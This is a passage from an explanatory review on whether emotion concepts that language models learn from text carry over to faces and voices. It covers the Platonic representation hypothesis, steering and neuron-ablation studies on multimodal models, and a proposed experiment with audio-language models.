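*Is Text All You Need?* (2026) describes a speech system that turns sound into mixtures of ordinary text tokens before passing it to a language model. A probe given only the frequencies of 1,000 common tokens identified the speaker's emotion 63.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for a probe on Whisper's averaged hidden states and 23.7% for always choosing the most common emotion. The tokens almost never included the name of an emotion, and the most frequent ones were unrelated pieces of words, so the probe relied on a statistical pattern that no human reader would notice. This result doesn't show whether the language model uses that pattern, which researchers can find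 out only by interfering with the pattern.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A serious counterargument is that a model may use one representation of fear for words, voices and faces. If so, the representation researchers find with text is the same one a frightened voice would activate once someone attaches an audio encoder.

The most general version of this idea is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models trained on text or images become more capable, they should represent the world in increasingly similar ways, because text and images both reflect the same world. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of objects, much as models see only text or images of the world.

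Two models have "similar" representations if they arrange things in roughly the same way relative to one another. If a language model represents terror as close to panic and far from contentment, a vision model should represent terrified faces as close to panicked ones and far from contented ones. Someone who attaches an encoder would then only have to align the two arrangements, which is much less work than teaching the language model about fear from scratch.

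The idea is somewhat plausible for emotion, because writers describe the same social world that cameras record. People cry at bad news in both novels and photographs, for example. But representations learned from text and from images can agree only about what both sources show. Writers exaggerate some cues and omit others, so a concept of fear learned from text may match dramatic faces better than ordinary ones. The hypothesis also gives no reason to expect a model to detect a slight tremor in a particular caller's voice if its encoder has dropped that detail.

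### Vectors from stories, tested on faces

Xing and colleagues tested the argument directly with pictures, using three vision-language models with about 8 billion parameters each (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3). They built vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from three sets of stories and four sets of images. The image sets were AffectNet, RAF-DB, computer-generated portraits, and computer-generated scenes with an emotional atmosphere.

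They first compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Story vectors and image vectors for the same emotion had an average similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31, depending on the model and the material. That is well above chance, since two random directions in Qwen3-VL's 4,096-dimensional hidden states would usually have a similarity within 0.03 of zero. But even at 0.31, the part of one vector that lies along the other makes up less than a tenth of its squared length.

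The relations between emotions matched better across stories and images. Xing and colleagues found the rotation that best aligned the story and image vectors for five emotions, then tested it on the sixth. For AffectNet and both computer-generated sets, the similarity for the sixth emotion was 0.29 to 0.53, clearly higher than with shuffled labels in all 27 comparisons. For RAF-DB, it was 0.08 to 0.21, and clearly higher than with shuffled labels in only four of nine comparisons.

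Testing on a left-out emotion was essential because fitting the rotation to all six emotions at once gave a high similarity even when the researchers replaced the image vectors with random directions. The similarity was 0.86 with random directions and 0.98 with the image vectors.

They then tried steering the models by showing each one a face, asking how the person felt, and adding an emotion vector to the hidden states at every position that held part of the image. In Qwen3-VL, a vector built from AffectNet faces raised the log-probability of the matching emotion word by 4.96 on average and lowered that of the other emotion words by 1.43. This made the matching word roughly 140 times as likely and each of the others about a quarter as likely. Random directions had almost no effect.

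Vectors built only from stories had similar effects in all three models. Subtracting a vector instead of adding it reversed the pattern. Story vectors from Ministral-3 even worked in Qwen3-VL, after the researchers aligned the two models using photographs unrelated to emotion.

This is the best evidence so far that a vector found with text can matter for faces. It suggests that models don't keep a "text" fear and a "picture" fear completely apart, though a researcher who had looked only at the low cosine similarities might well have concluded that they do.

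However, steering adds the emotion directly, so its effects don't show that a model can detect emotion in a face. The story vectors tend to make emotion words more likely, and the researchers measured the probability of those same words. Xing and colleagues also found that steered models then described visual cues that fitted the added emotion. The photograph hadn't changed, so the models were attributing the emotion to the face rather than detecting it there.

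The researchers tested detection with vectors built from faces. These vectors were good at finding clear examples of an emotion, and removing the directions they span damaged emotion recognition far more than removing random directions. But story-derived vectors have such low cosine similarity to the face-derived ones that they could be much worse at sorting unaltered faces, even if they steer just as well.

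The three models had also learned from pictures and text together before researchers built the vectors. Their concept of fear may match faces because training linked faces to words. Researchers would need vectors from a model trained only on text to find out whether training on text alone produces a concept that matches faces.

### The nearest evidence for voices

A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no comparable test for speech, which would involve building emotion vectors from text and applying them to recordings, but two studies come close.

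*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) finds emotion directions in Moshi, a model that can listen and speak at the same time, by subtracting its average hidden state for recordings of neutral speech from its average for recordings of emotional speech. The researchers then add these directions while Moshi talks, to change how it sounds. The experiment that is still missing would take emotion directions found with text and test them while a model listens to speech.

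Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, tested whether emotion neurons transfer between speech and faces. They used three models that, by their account, accept both sound and images. They identified the neurons most selective for each emotion, one set with podcast speech and another with AffectNet faces, then switched them off, as in the earlier work on audio-language models. The table gives the average fall in accuracy on the matching emotion, in percentage points.

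| Model | Faces, using neurons found with faces | Faces, using neurons found with speech | Speech, using neurons found with speech | Speech, using neurons found with faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 25.8 | 18.1 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 10.4 | 7.2 | 11.7 | 7.3 |

Neurons found with one kind of input had half to four-fifths as much effect on the other kind. Accuracy on the remaining emotions changed by only about a point on average, so the neurons weren't just important for every task. The models answered multiple-choice questions by letter, with the options in random order, which makes it less likely that the neurons just promote a word like "angry". But Zhao and colleagues accept that some late-layer neurons may help choose the answer and have little to do with perceiving the emotion.

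The models also recognized emotion in speech poorly before any interference, identifying only 27% to 37% of the emotions in the podcasts, compared with 20% for guessing.

The podcast speakers' words weren't fixed, so some neurons found with speech may respond to angry words rather than an angry tone of voice. In that case, the experiment would partly, if accidentally, test transfer from language to faces. Its success would then support the Platonic hypothesis, but it would be weaker evidence that the models recognize anger from tone of voice.

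### A decisive experiment

Researchers could test the missing link by combining methods that already exist. The experiment would have five steps:

1. Build a fear vector *v*, of length 1, from written stories. Ideally this would happen in a text-only model before anyone adds sound. DeSTA2.5-Audio, for example, joins a Whisper encoder to Llama 3.1 8B, so the vector could come from the original Llama.
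2. Record many speakers saying the same neutral sentences in frightened, angry, happy and calm voices. Ask other people what emotion they hear, so that the speakers' instructions aren't the only label.
3. Give the audio-language model each sentence as a transcript, as a recording, and as a transcript with a written cue such as "she says in a frightened voice".
4. Compare the model's hidden states *h* for frightened and calm versions of the same sentence by the same speaker: *Δ = v · (h_frightened − h_calm)*.
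5. Remove the vector from the hidden states while the model listens, *h′ = h − (h · v)v*, and see whether it gets worse at recognising fear. Then add the vector to calm recordings.

With the transcript alone, *Δ* is zero because the input is the same in both cases. Any difference between the recordings must therefore come from the sound. The written cue shows how strongly the vector responds when the model receives the cue as text instead of sound.

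Frightened voices are often louder and higher than calm ones, so researchers could mistake a response to volume for a response to fear. If the vector represents fear, it should respond more to frightened recordings than to angry or delighted ones of the same loudness. Researchers would also need a second vector, built from other recordings, to find out whether the model represents the delivery in a different direction. The table shows how they could interpret the results.

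| Does the text vector respond to the recording? | Does it respond to the written cue? | Further result | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Removing it makes the model worse at recognising fear | The concept found with text helps the model recognise a frightened voice |
| Yes | Yes | Removing it makes no difference | The information is readable, but the model doesn't depend on it |
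| No | Yes | The vector built from recordings responds | The model registers the delivery in a form that the text vector misses |
| No | Yes | The vector built from recordings doesn't respond either | The sound of fear was probably lost before this point in the model |
| No | No | Any | The text vector is a poor measure of fear cues, so the result says little about hearing |

If adding the vector to calm recordings makes the model answer "afraid", that would show only that the vector can produce this answer, which could happen in any of these cases. Removing the vector is a more informative test. The answers should again be letters in random order, and the model should still be able to transcribe the sentence and recognise the speaker's sex. Otherwise, the removal may have damaged its general ability to process speech.

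If the vector came from the original Llama and later audio training changed the language model a lot, a failure could mean that the model's internal coordinates had shifted. Rebuilding the vector from the same stories in the finished audio model would show whether they had.

The first outcome in the table would strongly support the opposing argument because it would extend the evidence from descriptions of a cue to the cue itself, at least for acted fear in one model. It would not settle whether the vector works like an appraisal or whether the model feels anything.

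### Failing on text doesn't mean failing on sound

Just as a model may handle text well but miss non-verbal cues, a model that accepts sound or pictures may do badly on written material and still recognise emotion in a voice or a face.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's low score for hidden emotions in Lv and colleagues' written test doesn't show whether it would do better with speech. A junior colleague's polite question may be hard to interpret on the page and much easier when you can hear the irritation in her voice. But Gemini might miss that irritation too, since audio models often rely on the words more than the tone.

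Some text items make failure almost certain. Chen and colleagues include a text-only version of their neutral sentences and ask what the person would "likely be feeling". If an actor said "It's eleven o'clock" in terror, a model that reads only the sentence and answers "neutral" is answering sensibly, even though the answer doesn't match the recording. Marking it wrong would measure what the transcript left out, not how the model would respond to the actor's voice.
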